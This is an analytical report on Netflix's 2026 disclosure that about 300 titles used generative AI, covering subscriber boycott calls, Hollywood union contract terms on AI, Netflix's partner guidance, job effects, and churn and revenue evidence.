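Not wanting to pay for Netflix is reason enough to cancel, and subscribers don't have to make any demands. But if they want to change how Netflix makes its programmes, the company learns very little from a cancellation with no stated reason. May made the objection to AI harder to isolate by also complaining about shows Netflix had dropped. He wrote that *The Boroughs* had a 96% score on the review site Rotten Tomatoes when Netflix dropped it, and he also listed *Alice in Borderland* and *Terminator Zero*. These may be excellent reasons to leave, but Netflix could respond to them by renewing more series and using just as much AI.

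News and web searches found individual columns and comments, but no organised campaign to get subscribers to cancel Netflix over AI, and no organiser who had made the demand clearer. The closest was a Change.org petition, *Stop Generated AI From Invading The Animation Industry*, which calls on studios and policymakers to adopt guidelines and regulations but is not aimed at Netflix in particular. The searches may have missed a small campaign, but May did not point his readers to one.

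Creative Bloq and TechRadar, where Buglass and Davies wrote about their disappointment with Netflix, both belong to the publisher Future. So does Tom's Guide, which asked its staff on 9 August what would make them leave the service, in *What would it take for you to cancel Netflix?*. There is no sign that Future coordinated these articles, and cancelling Netflix is an obvious topic for a technology site. But several articles from one publisher are weaker evidence of a movement than the same number from unconnected publishers.

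A boycott might not need to be enormous to matter. Netflix expects revenue of about $51 billion in 2026, or roughly $155 for each subscribing household. If, for illustration, generative AI cut its $20 billion content budget by 1%, Netflix would save $200 million. It would lose the same amount if about 1.3 million households, or 0.4% of its subscribers, stayed away for a year. Even so, persuading that many households to leave, and to stay away when a favourite series returns, would normally take an organiser, a clear demand and a lot of publicity.

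Netflix would also need to know that subscribers had left because of AI. Earlier in July, some social media users had called for a boycott over its synopsis of *Gone with the Wind*, according to Bored Panda's *Netflix's 'Gone With The Wind' Synopsis Has Fans Calling For A Boycott* (2026). In October 2025 Elon Musk had urged people to cancel over transgender content in children's programmes, according to news coverage cited in a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, a network of investors. The proposal asked Netflix's board to commission a report on the financial risks of what it called the company's "ideological positioning". Shareholders critical of AI could ask for a similar report on generative AI, and the board would then know exactly what they wanted, which it could not learn from an unexplained cancellation.

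## Production workers, unions and the rules on AI

Unions are better placed than subscribers to make specific demands about AI, because they negotiate contracts with the studios and can strike. News and web searches found no union that replied directly to Netflix's figure of roughly 300 titles, but they may have missed a social media post or a message to members. By July the actors, writers and directors had agreed on new AI rules with the studios. Those rules do little for effects artists at outside companies, even though Netflix says it uses AI most in post-production.

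### What unions said after July

In September, The Verge asked studios and unions about AI researchers' recent warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. According to an extract in the Labor Heritage Foundation's *What Hollywood Thinks About Existential AI Warnings* (2026), SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and the Writers Guild of America East answered, but Netflix, Disney and Amazon did not. Entertainment unions wanted the public to stay focused on what AI was already doing, probably including at Netflix, though The Verge had not asked about Netflix's use of AI.

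On 4 December, IATSE, which represents over 170,000 technicians and craftspeople in the United States and Canada, announced a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation to study how AI affects entertainment workers (IATSE, 2026). Ziyaad Bhorat, a vice president at Mozilla, said the technology industry had mostly courted studios and famous performers, while the real change was happening "below the line", the industry's term for the crew. The announcement does not mention Netflix or demand anything from a studio.

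IATSE published principles in 2023 that accept AI as a tool for its members as long as they do not lose their jobs to it, according to an article from Duke University. Ted Sarandos also calls AI a tool, but he has not attached that condition.

The Animation Guild, which is part of IATSE, publicly objected when Disney agreed to license its characters to OpenAI. Cartoon Brew reported that the guild was concerned about the consequences for its members and for families who watch Disney's work. Netflix gave the guild less to respond to because it did not name any animated titles among the 300.

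Unions outside the United States were also worried about AI before Netflix published its figure. *AI's increased impact on the film industry* (Ziegler) reports that the president of the Canadian performers' union ACTRA Toronto invited members to a meeting on 23 June whose topics included "resisting AI". German voice actors had already begun refusing to work for Netflix over its AI training clause.

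Timing may explain some of the silence in Hollywood. The directors ratified their new contract on 26 June and the actors' contract took effect on 1 July, so the leaders of both unions had spent the weeks before Netflix's letter presenting those deals as protection against AI.

### What the actors, writers and directors won

AI was one of the main issues in the 2023 writers' and actors' strikes. The writers' contract that followed requires companies to disclose any AI-generated material they give a writer and bars them from forcing writers to use AI tools, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. The directors' 2023 contract stopped studios from handing directors' creative work to generative AI, according to RedShark News.

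The actors mainly won rules on digital replicas. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) distinguishes replicas that a production makes in connection with an actor's employment, perhaps by scanning the actor, from independently created replicas, which the producer did not make and the actor may already own. The 2023 contract also covered "synthetics", which are AI-generated characters that look like real people but not like anyone identifiable.

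SAG-AFTRA members approved a new four-year contract with over 91% in favour, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the main changes to the 2023 rules, which appear below.

| Use of AI | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Dubbing an actor into another language with a replica | The producer does not need consent | The producer needs consent if filming starts on or after 1 July 2027 |
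| Using an independently created replica | The producer needs consent and pays into benefit funds, but the fee is negotiable | The actor gets at least the daily minimum, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would earn them |
| Altering a performance with a replica | The producer does not need further consent if the change fits what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded" | The same, but only a script that the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene counts |
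| Using a synthetic in a human role | The producer must notify the union and bargain | The producer must also show that the synthetic adds "significant additional value" |

Software can now build a replica of an actor from a film's ordinary footage, without a scan. The new contract gives actors the same protection against these replicas as against scanned ones. It also bars producers from using a replica to get around a strike if the actor could have refused to do the work.

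SAG-AFTRA was expected to ask for a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, under which a producer using a synthetic performer would pay into a fund what a union actor would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap, for its article *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, that the tax was a nonstarter, partly because studios were not yet using synthetic performers. The union got the "significant additional value" test instead, and can seek damages higher than an actor's fee if a producer breaks the rules.

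The contract does not define "significant additional value", but it requires the producer to compare the synthetic with a digital replica of a union actor as well as with the actor in person, so a stunt's danger doesn't automatically justify using a synthetic. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and thinks the delay and uncertainty will discourage producers. That seems plausible for a leading role. The rule may not cover Netflix's enhanced crowds, because it applies to a synthetic in "a role", and one face among thousands of spectators may not count as one.

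The rules on AI training are weaker. A producer must notify SAG-AFTRA in writing if it is paid to license actors' performances to an unaffiliated company for training a commercial AI system that the public can use. It must also discuss the licence if the union asks. The Writers Guild has a similar clause for scripts and the films based on them, according to the WGA summary of its 2026 contract. The unions can ask about pay in these discussions, but the clauses do not guarantee any.

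RedShark News thought the writers had traded stronger AI terms for health plan funding. This is plausible, since the WGA says the deal should bring the plan at least $321 million in extra contributions over four years, and it called the plan a key focus of the talks. The writers did keep all their protections from 2023.

These training clauses would apparently not require Netflix to notify either union if it trained tools from InterPositive or the effects group Eyeline on its own films, because Netflix owns both and no unaffiliated company would be involved. Gilligan's complaint about plagiarism was about companies that take other people's work, but actors might be just as unhappy to learn that an employer had trained a model on their old performances.

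The directors' contract is the most relevant to Netflix's effects work. It reinforces directors' authority over AI-generated footage and makes studios more open about using AI, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. Studios will also pay for a programme to teach directors new skills. Members approved the contract "overwhelmingly", according to a statement from the guild's president, Christopher Nolan, and its executive director (DGA, 2026). A director who objects to an AI-generated crowd is now in a stronger position, but can also choose to accept it, and the contract gives no say to the compositor who would otherwise have built it.

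### Effects artists and other crew

Crews and animators did not negotiate new main contracts in 2026. Their current ones date from 2024, when some members already thought the AI terms were poor. Set designers recommended voting against IATSE's deal, according to TheWrap's *These IATSE Artists Are Voting ‘No’ on Their Next Contract*. They complained that actors could choose whether a studio replicated them, while designers got no protection for the way they draw, build models and illustrate.

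Netflix's own account of its AI use seems to support that complaint. The A.V. Club reported that at the Busan film festival in October 2026, Netflix executive Sung Q Lee listed production design and working out set dressing among the uses of AI, along with editing and effects. Designers are paid for their drawings even if the drawings never appear on screen.

The Animation Guild's contract covers Netflix, Disney and Warner Bros. Discovery. Knoblauch reported in *The Animation Guild ratified its new contract with studios* that the contract raised wages by 7% in the first year but did not address AI concerns that some members considered critical. The contract lasts three years, so the guild should be able to negotiate on AI again in 2027. The guild will also have more members at Netflix by then, because production staff at the company's animation studio voted to unionise in late December 2025,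 according to Cartoon Brew.

Effects workers have much less union coverage. In 2023, effects staff at Marvel became the first all-effects bargaining unit to join IATSE. The union later announced first contracts at Marvel, Walt Disney Pictures and the *Avatar* films.

*Apple Studios VFX Workers Secure First IATSE Union Contract* (Lang, 2026) reported on 1 October that Apple's effects staff had also secured a first contract. It includes the AI protections from IATSE's main agreement with the studios, along with minimum pay, overtime and health cover. The contract took more than two years to secure. After Apple refused to recognise the union voluntarily, the workers voted 12 to 0 to join. For viewers who followed May's advice and switched to Apple TV, the contract is a more concrete difference from Netflix than an advertisement about make-up artists.

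But the Apple group had only 17 members when it began. They all worked directly for Apple and included supervisors, coordinators, people who film reference footage and people who manage data. Studios normally buy most of their finished effects shots from outside companies, and the new contract does not cover those companies' artists. Those artists may work on an Apple series under contracts with no AI terms.

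Many of these companies are also outside the United States. Creative Bloq reported that the Argentine companies K&S Films and CONTROL Studio were responsible for the AI shot in *El Eternauta*, and that CONTROL delivered about 200 effects shots for the series. An American contract would not normally protect CONTROL's artists. Netflix operates in 190 countries, according to StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production*, and Hollywood unions have no agreement in many of them.

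### Netflix's guidance for partners

For artists outside the unions, Netflix's own guidance may be the only AI rule that applies to a production. Netflix published the guidance in August 2025, a month after disclosing the AI shot in *El Eternauta*. It applies to "partner vendors", which could include post-production subcontractors, according to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*.

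The guidance has five principles, which Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted on his blog that November. In plainer words, a production should be able to confirm that:

1. The output does not copy recognisable parts of material the production does not own, or infringe copyright.
2. The AI tools do not store, reuse or train on the production's material.
3. The tools run in a secure business system where possible.
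4. The generated material is temporary and will not be in the finished film or series.
5. The production is not using AI to replace or create performances, or to replace union-covered work, without consent.

If a production partner can answer "yes" to all five principles, telling a contact at Netflix may be enough. If any answer is "no" or "unsure", the partner must ask Netflix before going ahead and may need written approval. TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* reports that the same principles apply when an effects company combines several AI tools into its own system.

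The fourth principle does not rule out the 17 minutes in *The American Experiment* that Netflix told shareholders about in July 2026, even though they are in the finished series. Failing a principle means only that the partner has to ask Netflix first. According to ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use*, a partner needs written approval in advance to include any generative AI in the final product. The makers of *The American Experiment* could therefore use AI battles if Netflix agreed, and Netflix was unlikely to refuse something it later praised to investors.

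The guidance suggests that Netflix once saw AI footage in a finished title as an exception. Netflix may have relaxed the rule since November 2025, or it may approve a lot of requests.

If partners have followed the approval rule, Netflix should have a written record of every production that put generative AI on screen. It could use those records to say how many of the 300 titles contain AI footage and how many used AI only for planning, which many subscribers want to know. But the records may be incomplete. The copyright lawyer Mark Lezama said the guidance would only be as effective as partners' compliance, according to Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix’s AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review*.

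Partners may also need approval to generate a main character, use personal data or imitate a public figure or someone who has died. Netflix's example of a main character is a second killer doll for *Squid Game*, Creative Bloq reports. The rule on imitating the dead would cover Gene Wilder's voice. But Netflix decides whether to grant approval for its own programmes, so the rule does more to prevent partners from using AI in these ways without Netflix's knowledge than to limit Netflix itself.

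Creative Bloq thought the guidance was hypocritical, because Netflix protects its own material from AI training but accepts tools that may have been trained on other people's. The criticism is fair, because the first principle concerns what a tool produces. A model trained on scraped pictures can meet it as long as its output doesn't look too much like any of them.

InterPositive, which Netflix bought after it wrote the guidance, may not satisfy the second principle. A production can feed the system its own raw footage, and if the system learns from that footage, the partner could not truthfully say that the tool doesn't train on production material. Netflix can approve this, and a tool it owns poses less risk, since the rule seems intended mainly to keep Netflix's footage out of other companies' models.

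Of the five principles, the fifth does the most for workers. As Cineuropa describes it, AI should not replace the roles of actors, writers and crew members without agreements in place. But the principle refers to "union-covered" work, so it does little for an effects artist without a union. The five principles also do not require a partner to consult its artists, tell them that AI will do part of a job or keep them employed.

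### Does AI destroy jobs or pay for extra shots?

Netflix says AI lets productions keep shots they would otherwise have cut. ScreenHub's *Netflix confirms around 300 of its programs have used generative AI* (2026) replied that spending the original, higher amount would have created jobs. Both claims can be true of different shots, so the effect on employment depends on how many of the AI shots would otherwise have been cut.

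Suppose a crowd shot takes ten weeks of artists' time by conventional methods and five weeks with AI, roughly in line with Netflix's claim of half the cost for *The American Experiment*. Artists lose five weeks of work if the production would have paid for the conventional shot, but gain five weeks if it would have cut the shot. The total amount of work for effects artists stays the same only if half of the AI shots would otherwise have been cut.

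With a faster tool, more of the AI shots must be extra ones to make up for the lost work. If AI cuts the same shot from ten weeks to one, in line with Sarandos's tenfold claim for *El Eternauta*, artists lose nine weeks of work on each shot they would have made anyway and gain one week on each extra shot. Nine in ten of the AI shots would then have to be extra to keep the total amount of work from falling. Netflix said in its letter that productions would have left out key shots "in some cases", and Sarandos said "in many of the cases". Neither phrase suggests a share close to nine in ten, and "some" may mean well below half.

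This is only an illustration, since costs do not always fall in proportion to hours, and Netflix might spend the savings on other productions that hire effects artists. But it shows why "some shots would not exist without AI" is a weak answer to people worried about jobs, even if it is true.

*El Eternauta* is a poor example of job losses from AI. The AI shot lasted about two seconds, according to Creative Bloq, and CONTROL's artists delivered some 200 shots for the series. AI use on that scale hardly changes how many people a production needs.

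The Korean director Kang Yun-sung, who spoke beside Lee at Busan, gave a more worrying example for artists. He said AI had cut the planned cost of his film *The Gulf of Aden* by around 40%, and that this was "not just from replacing CG and VFX" but also from a shorter shoot. Kang openly counted replaced effects work as a saving, which Netflix's executives have avoided doing. However, the figure is his own estimate for an unreleased film, and investors might have refused to finance a more expensive version, in which case nobody would have worked on it.

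Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, Duke University reports, and production jobs fell by over 35% between October 2022 and February 2026. These figures do not separate effects or animation from other work, and comparable figures for those two trades are hard to find.

The fall also began too early for AI to explain most of it. Netflix did not disclose AI footage in a finished series until July 2025, after Hollywood had been through two long strikes. The WGA also blames an industry contraction for the loss of writing jobs. If studios make fewer series, they need fewer compositors, whatever software they use. Work moving abroad also complicates the figures, because a job that moves from Los Angeles to London is counted as lost in Los Angeles even though someone is still doing it.

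AI could still have eliminated some of the jobs, or it could be the reason studios do not refill them when production recovers. The figures end in February 2026, before Netflix bought InterPositive, so they would miss most of any effect that company's tools have on jobs.

Employment figures would also not show "deskilling", in which people keep their jobs but lose the skilled part of the work. For example, an artist who used to design crowds and now repairs generated faces still counts as employed. *The Limits of Disruption* notes that existing research on AI often stresses the risk of deskilling alongside displacement.

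The most useful evidence would be how many hours artists spend on each finished shot, and how many shots each production orders, at the same companies before and after they adopted AI. If hours per shot fell and orders did not rise enough to make up for it, AI would be the likely cause of the drop in work, wherever the work was done. Effects companies probably have much of this data already, because they estimate hours when they bid for a job. The Animation Guild could ask Netflix for similar figures on animation when it negotiates its next contract.

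## Whether subscribers left, and what Netflix said next

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published evidence that many people had left Netflix over generative AI. In October the company told investors that churn, the share of subscribers who cancel in a given period, was lower than a year earlier. This makes a large boycott very unlikely. But 100,000 households could have cancelled over AI without anyone outside Netflix being able to tell.

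### What Netflix still publishes

Churn would be the most direct evidence, but Netflix only says whether it is rising or falling. In 2025, the company also stopped publishing its membership total every quarter, and it now gives the number only occasionally. In its January letter, Netflix (2026) said it had passed 325 million paid memberships in the last quarter of 2025. In a July *Netflix postQ*, Ansari and Savla (2026) put the total at 335.7 million.

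Growth in Netflix's total membership can hide cancellations from a boycott, because new members replace the ones who leave. *Netflix Mentioned India Six Times in Its Latest Shareholder Letter. Here’s Why* (Sunny K S, 2026) reported record membership additions in India in the third quarter. If 1,000 people cancel in Chicago and 1,000 join in Mumbai, the total stays the same, but Netflix earns less because its Indian plans are cheaper.

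Netflix publishes its revenue every quarter, together with a forecast for the next one. It made its third-quarter forecast on 16 July, before critics had responded to the 300 titles, so comparing that forecast with actual revenue could help show whether subscribers left. But revenue also depends on prices, advertising and exchange rates.

View hours, the total time members spend watching, are less useful. Netflix's total for the first half of 2026 was more than 97 billion hours, up 2% from a year earlier, but that period ended before the July disclosure. Netflix's move to annual reports doesn't necessarily hide the months when a boycott might have happened, because the report on the second half would have come out in early 2027 anyway. If the annual report gives only a total for 2026, readers can subtract the first-half total to get the second half.

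Research firms also estimate Netflix's churn. MediaPost's *Netflix Monthly Subscriber Churn Still Lowest At 2%* (2026) reported the 2% estimate on 26 June, three weeks before the disclosure. That figure can serve as a baseline, but no comparable estimate for August or September seems to be public.

Even perfect churn figures would miss some of a boycott. Many people subscribe for one series, leave, and come back for another. Someone who cancelled in May and then decided in July, because of AI, not to return would appear in the figures only as an ordinary May cancellation.

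### How many cancellations would show

If 100,000 households paying $20 a month cancelled, Netflix would lose $6 million over three months, or about 0.05% of its second-quarter revenue of $12.56 billion. News reports usually round the company's revenue to the nearest $10 million, so a loss that small might not change the reported figure.

Twenty dollars a month is a reasonable assumption for North America. Netflix earned $5.43 billion, including advertising, in the United States and Canada in the second quarter. If it had about 90 million members there, close to the last number it published, that is roughly $20 per member each month. The worldwide average is much lower, at about $12.50 a month, based on $12.56 billion for the quarter and 335.7 million members.

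| Households that leave for a whole quarter | Loss at $20 a month | Loss at the worldwide average |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $6 million (0.05% of revenue) | $3.7 million (0.03%) |
| 500,000 | $30 million (0.24%) | $19 million (0.15%) |
| 1 million | $60 million (0.48%) | $37 million (0.30%) |
| 3 million | $180 million (1.43%) | $112 million (0.89%) |

Netflix's past forecasts give a rough idea of how large a loss would have to be before anyone noticed. In October 2025 the company forecast revenue of $11.96 billion for the following quarter, according to The Desk (2025), and it earned $12.05 billion. The forecast was off by about $90 million, with no obvious crisis. To cut quarterly revenue by that much, a boycott would need about 1.5 million households paying $20 a month, or 2.4 million paying the worldwide average.

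Losses from a July boycott would also have started late, because people who cancel normally keep the service until their billing month ends. Someone who read Tom May's Creative Bloq article on 25 July and cancelled that day would, on average, have kept the service until the second week of August. If 100,000 households paying $20 a month had done so, Netflix would have lost about $3.4 million in the third quarter, rather than the $6 million they would have paid over the full quarter.

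Churn is a more sensitive measure, but only if someone publishes it precisely. With 90 million North American members and churn of 2%, about 1.8 million would cancel in an ordinary month. Another 100,000 would raise churn to 2.1%, which reporters would still round to 2% in a headline. Reaching 2.5% would take about 450,000 extra cancellations in one month.

### The third-quarter results

Netflix reported its third-quarter results on 20 October. Revenue was $12.87 billion, about $10 million more than the company had forecast in July. Xinhua's *Netflix Q3 net profit rises nearly 44 pct* (2026) reports that Netflix attributed the growth mainly to more members and higher prices, with help from advertising and exchange rates.

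Netflix also cut its advertising forecast for the year from about $3 billion to $2.7 billion. Advertising may therefore have fallen short in the third quarter too, in which case subscriptions or exchange rates made up the difference. These results make a boycott by millions of people unlikely, but a loss of $10 million or $20 million could easily go unnoticed in them.

The statement on churn is stronger evidence. According to EconoTimes' *Netflix Says Member Churn Improved Year Over Year in Third Quarter* (2026), Netflix said churn had improved worldwide and in the United States, and was better than the company had expected. The American result matters most here because much of the criticism of the July disclosure was in English, and a rise in American cancellations would not be offset in that result by growth in India.

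Netflix's statement to investors that churn had improved is probably true, because a listed company would risk a lawsuit by saying so if churn had risen. But Netflix has an interest in sounding healthy, and it gave no number. The improvement is more impressive because Netflix had raised its American prices earlier in the year, and price rises usually make some subscribers leave.

Some subscribers may still have left over AI even though churn improved. For example, churn would have improved if 50,000 people cancelled over AI but 300,000 fewer than a year earlier cancelled for other reasons. Netflix was also trying to keep and attract members at the time. In July it told shareholders that it was testing free trials again outside the United States and Britain, and that it had offered existing members temporary upgrades in various countries.

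### Why people watched less

A week after the results, The A.V. Club's *Fewer subscribers are using their Netflix accounts* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that is not evidence of a boycott, though it could easily be mistaken for it. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that customers were opening Netflix on fewer days each month than a couple of years earlier, which Netflix measures internally as "qualified play days". Total viewing time had still risen by a couple of percentage points because the company had more subscribers.

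Viewing per member began falling long before July. Stout (2026), in *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results*, cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the average member watched 66 hours a month in the first half of 2023 and watches about 49 hours now. Dividing Netflix's 97 billion hours over six months among 335.7 million members gives a similar current figure, about 48 hours a month each. That calculation uses only viewing up to June, so AI news in July can't have caused the fall.

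Some of the decline may come from Netflix's wide crackdown on password sharing, which began in 2023, rather than from people losing interest. When two households that had shared one account each got their own, the number of members doubled but the amount of viewing didn't, so average viewing per member fell.

Apptopia, which tracks app use, estimated that churn among American users of the Netflix app was 16.6% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Netflix Heads Into Earnings as Estimated U.S. App-User Churn Rises* (2026). This is a relative increase, so if 10% of users had stopped opening the app a year earlier, the new figure would be 11.7%.

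Apptopia counts people as lost if they used the app in one 30-day period and did not open it in the next, even if they kept paying for Netflix. It had already reported a 7.8% rise before this one, so the trend probably started before Netflix's disclosure.

There are better explanations for people watching less. The Irish Times' *Netflix sales growth to slow for fourth quarter* (2026) reported that Netflix had struggled to attract viewers to new shows and new seasons of old ones. In a July note quoted by Fortune, Alicia Reese of the investment firm Wedbush wrote that viewers were spreading their attention across YouTube, social media, free channels and podcasts rather than abandoning Netflix.

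Ted Sarandos also blamed the programmes. "We need better execution in the U.S.," he said on the October call, according to The A.V. Club's *Netflix broke itself breaking Hollywood* (2026). He said the American business was working but growing more slowly than the company would like. Days earlier, Netflix had replaced its chief content officer, Bela Bajaria, with Peter Rice and announced plans to cut nearly 1,000 jobs, about 6% of its staff.

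An executive would be unlikely to volunteer that customers were leaving over AI, so his silence about a boycott proves little. But replacing the head of programming is an expensive step, which suggests that Netflix believes its American slate is the problem. Lucy Buglass and Rowan Davies had made similar complaints about Netflix's programmes in July.

### The share price

Netflix's shares closed at $74.35 on 16 July and fell another 8% to 9% after the company published its letter that afternoon. A boycott could not have caused the drop, because investors sold within hours, before most subscribers had heard about the 300 titles and nine days before May's article.

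Investors had other reasons to sell. Estrada (2026), in *Netflix stock hits a 52-week low after earnings*, reported that the shares had already lost roughly a third of their value since April. Netflix had forecast third-quarter revenue of $12.86 billion, below the about $13 billion that Wall Street expected. The first question on the earnings call was about why growth was slowing, according to the transcript Netflix (2026) published.

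Morningstar's *Netflix Earnings* suggested that the biggest reason for the market's reaction was Netflix's decision to publish its viewing figures less often, which investors could take as a sign that the figures would get worse. Morningstar believed the market had overreacted. Investors who cared about AI in production probably liked the news, because Sarandos had presented AI as a way to make expensive footage at half the cost.

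The shares fell again in October, by more than 5% in after-hours trading, according to Manfredi (2026) in *Netflix Warns of Disappointing Q4 Revenue As Growth Questions Remain*. Netflix had just forecast growth of 11.5% for the fourth quarter, compared with 17.6% a year earlier. Ortutay and Chapman (2026), in *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower*, pointed to the lower advertising forecast, which Netflix blamed on the slow rollout of advertising features, not on subscribers leaving.

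*Netflix Explains How It Will Fix Its Growth Problem* (Cheng and Manfredi, 2026) noted that the shares had by then lost 45% in 12 months. Revenue growth had been slowing for most of the year, from 17.6% at the end of 2025 to 16.2%, then 13.4%, then 11.8%. Most of that slowdown came before the disclosure and the boycott calls that followed it. Netflix was still growing, and its quarterly profit had risen by 44%.

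### Boycotts with better data

Disney faced a much clearer test in September 2025, when its network ABC suspended Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show over remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. People posted screenshots of their cancelled Disney+ subscriptions. Antenna, a firm that tracks subscriptions, estimated that the share of US subscribers who cancelled rose that month from 4% to 8% at Disney+ and from 5% to 10% at Hulu, which Disney also runs.

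Antenna's figures do not show why each subscriber left, and some will have cancelled because Disney announced higher prices the same month. Still, a sudden doubling at two services is hard to explain without Kimmel. If Netflix's North American churn had also doubled, about 1.8 million more households would have left in a month. At $20 a month each, Netflix would have lost nearly $110 million for every quarter they stayed away, and it could not have said that American churn had improved.

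The Kimmel campaign had advantages that May's campaign lacked. People knew what had happened and when, and Disney could meet the demand by putting the show back on air, which it did within a week. Unions, celebrities and politicians had also protested, so subscribers were not solely responsible for the show's return. Netflix, by contrast, would have to change how it makes hundreds of titles, and May's campaign had not specified which changes would be enough.

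A few weeks later, in October 2025, Elon Musk called on people to cancel Netflix over transgender content. Musk has a far larger audience than Creative Bloq, yet Netflix beat its forecast by about $90 million that quarter and passed 325 million memberships.

Some people surely canceled, but the last season of *Stranger Things*, one of Netflix's biggest series, came out that quarter and would have brought others in. The results put a rough limit on the damage but don't show how many people followed Musk's advice.

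Liedtke (2025), in *Netflix falls 6% as it snaps 6-quarter streak with surprise miss*, reported that Netflix's shares also fell that month after its earnings came in below expectations. The dates alone might have suggested that "Cancel Netflix" caused the drop. Netflix said it would have beaten its operating margin forecast without an unexpected expense from a tax dispute in Brazil.

Musk's campaign began when the third quarter of 2025 was almost over, so that quarter is a fair baseline for the improvement Netflix reported this October. The fourth quarter of 2025 is a worse baseline for the next set of results. If the campaign raised churn that quarter, churn in late 2026 could look better by comparison even if some people were leaving over AI.

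Another reason to be careful with angry posts is that they can be a bad predictor of sales. In 2020 the head of Goya Foods, an American food company, praised President Trump, and social media filled with calls for a boycott. The marketing researchers Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that Goya's sales rose by 22% because supporters bought more, but the increase was gone within three weeks. The case is not a close match for Netflix, because nobody is likely to subscribe in support of AI-generated crowds.

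A boycott can also work without reducing sales much. The sociologist Brayden King studied American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and found that companies were more likely to give in when the boycott got a lot of media attention and when their reputations had already declined. Netflix was in a weak position by autumn 2026, with its shares down and its programming under attack, but it didn't face weeks of front-page coverage about AI. Most of the July coverage came from technology and entertainment sites, and by October the business press was writing about advertising, layoffs and hours watched.

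### What viewers say and what they do

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how important it was to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text were made by AI or by people. Three in four said it was extremely or very important, but just over half had little or no confidence that they could tell. The survey is evidence that many people want labels, but not that they would give up a streaming service that refused to provide them.

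The YouGov and Meltwater surveys of attitudes to AI also don't show whether Netflix lost subscribers over it, because neither asked whether people had cancelled a subscription for that reason. A useful survey would contact people who had recently left Netflix, ask for their main reason before mentioning AI, and then offer AI as one option alongside price, cancelled shows and having nothing to watch. If the interviewer mentions AI first, some people will agree that it bothered them even if they left because of the price.

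Threatening to cancel is easier than cancelling, which means giving up a half-finished series and perhaps explaining to a partner or child why their programmes have gone. Buglass and Davies both wrote about AI as a reason to leave, but neither said they had left. Social media could also understate the number of cancellations, because some people cancel without saying so publicly.

Eric Clark, a fund manager quoted by Estrada, said he always asks people what would make them cancel Netflix and has found that everyone wants it to do better. His informal poll is no more scientific than a journalist's choice of Reddit comments, and his fund has its own reasons for optimism, but his finding fits the low churn.

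Box office figures are better evidence of behaviour, because people have to buy a ticket. *Run to the West*, a Korean film promoted as the country's first fully AI-assisted feature, did very badly in cinemas in 2025 and critics disliked its visuals, according to The A.V. Club. Audiences may well reject films visibly made with AI, but plenty of bad films fail without it, and this film's failure is weak evidence of whether a Netflix subscriber would object to 17 minutes of battles in a documentary that reviewers liked.

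### The Busan panel and Netflix's policy

Kang Yun-sung, one of the producers of *Run to the West*, appeared beside Netflix's Sung Q Lee at the Busan film festival in October. The A.V. Club spread Lee's "about 300" titles over several years instead of dating them to 2026, for reasons that are still unclear. Its article took the number from The Hollywood Reporter but put only the words "about 300" in quotation marks, so the longer period may be The A.V. Club's own interpretation.

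Lee was most likely repeating the July figure. Netflix had reached roughly 300 titles by mid-July, and at the same pace it would have passed 400 by the time he spoke. The count may have grown more slowly after July, since a series that used AI in both March and September counts only once. But Netflix had described its use of the technology as "scaling quickly", so the actual 2026 count should have grown at least slightly in those three months.

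Kang estimated that AI cut the planned cost of *The Gulf of Aden* by about 40%, a much larger saving than any Netflix has claimed. Sarandos said that AI halved the cost of 17 minutes of footage. If such footage took up a tenth of a production's budget, halving its cost would save 5% overall. Kang's estimate covers the whole film, including the shoot. A shorter shoot means fewer paid days for camera operators, electricians and drivers, who rarely come up in arguments about AI and visual effects.

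Both men suggested that the fuss about AI came mainly from Hollywood, while Asian filmmakers saw a useful tool. But German voice actors and Canadian performers had objected too. Korean filmmakers may still be more receptive to AI, though the failure of *Run to the West* suggests that Korean audiences are no easier to please.

Netflix doesn't appear to have changed its policy on generative AI between July and early December. It had not published a list of the 300 titles, promised to label them or announced stricter rules for its partners. It also kept the AI version of Gene Wilder's voice in *Wonka's The Golden Ticket* despite the complaints about the trailer.

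Bajaria's departure is the change most likely to affect the company's approach. She had said in March that new tools should not replace creative workers or crews. Rice took over on 26 October, overseeing series, films and live events worldwide, and does not seem to have said publicly whether he will keep to that position.
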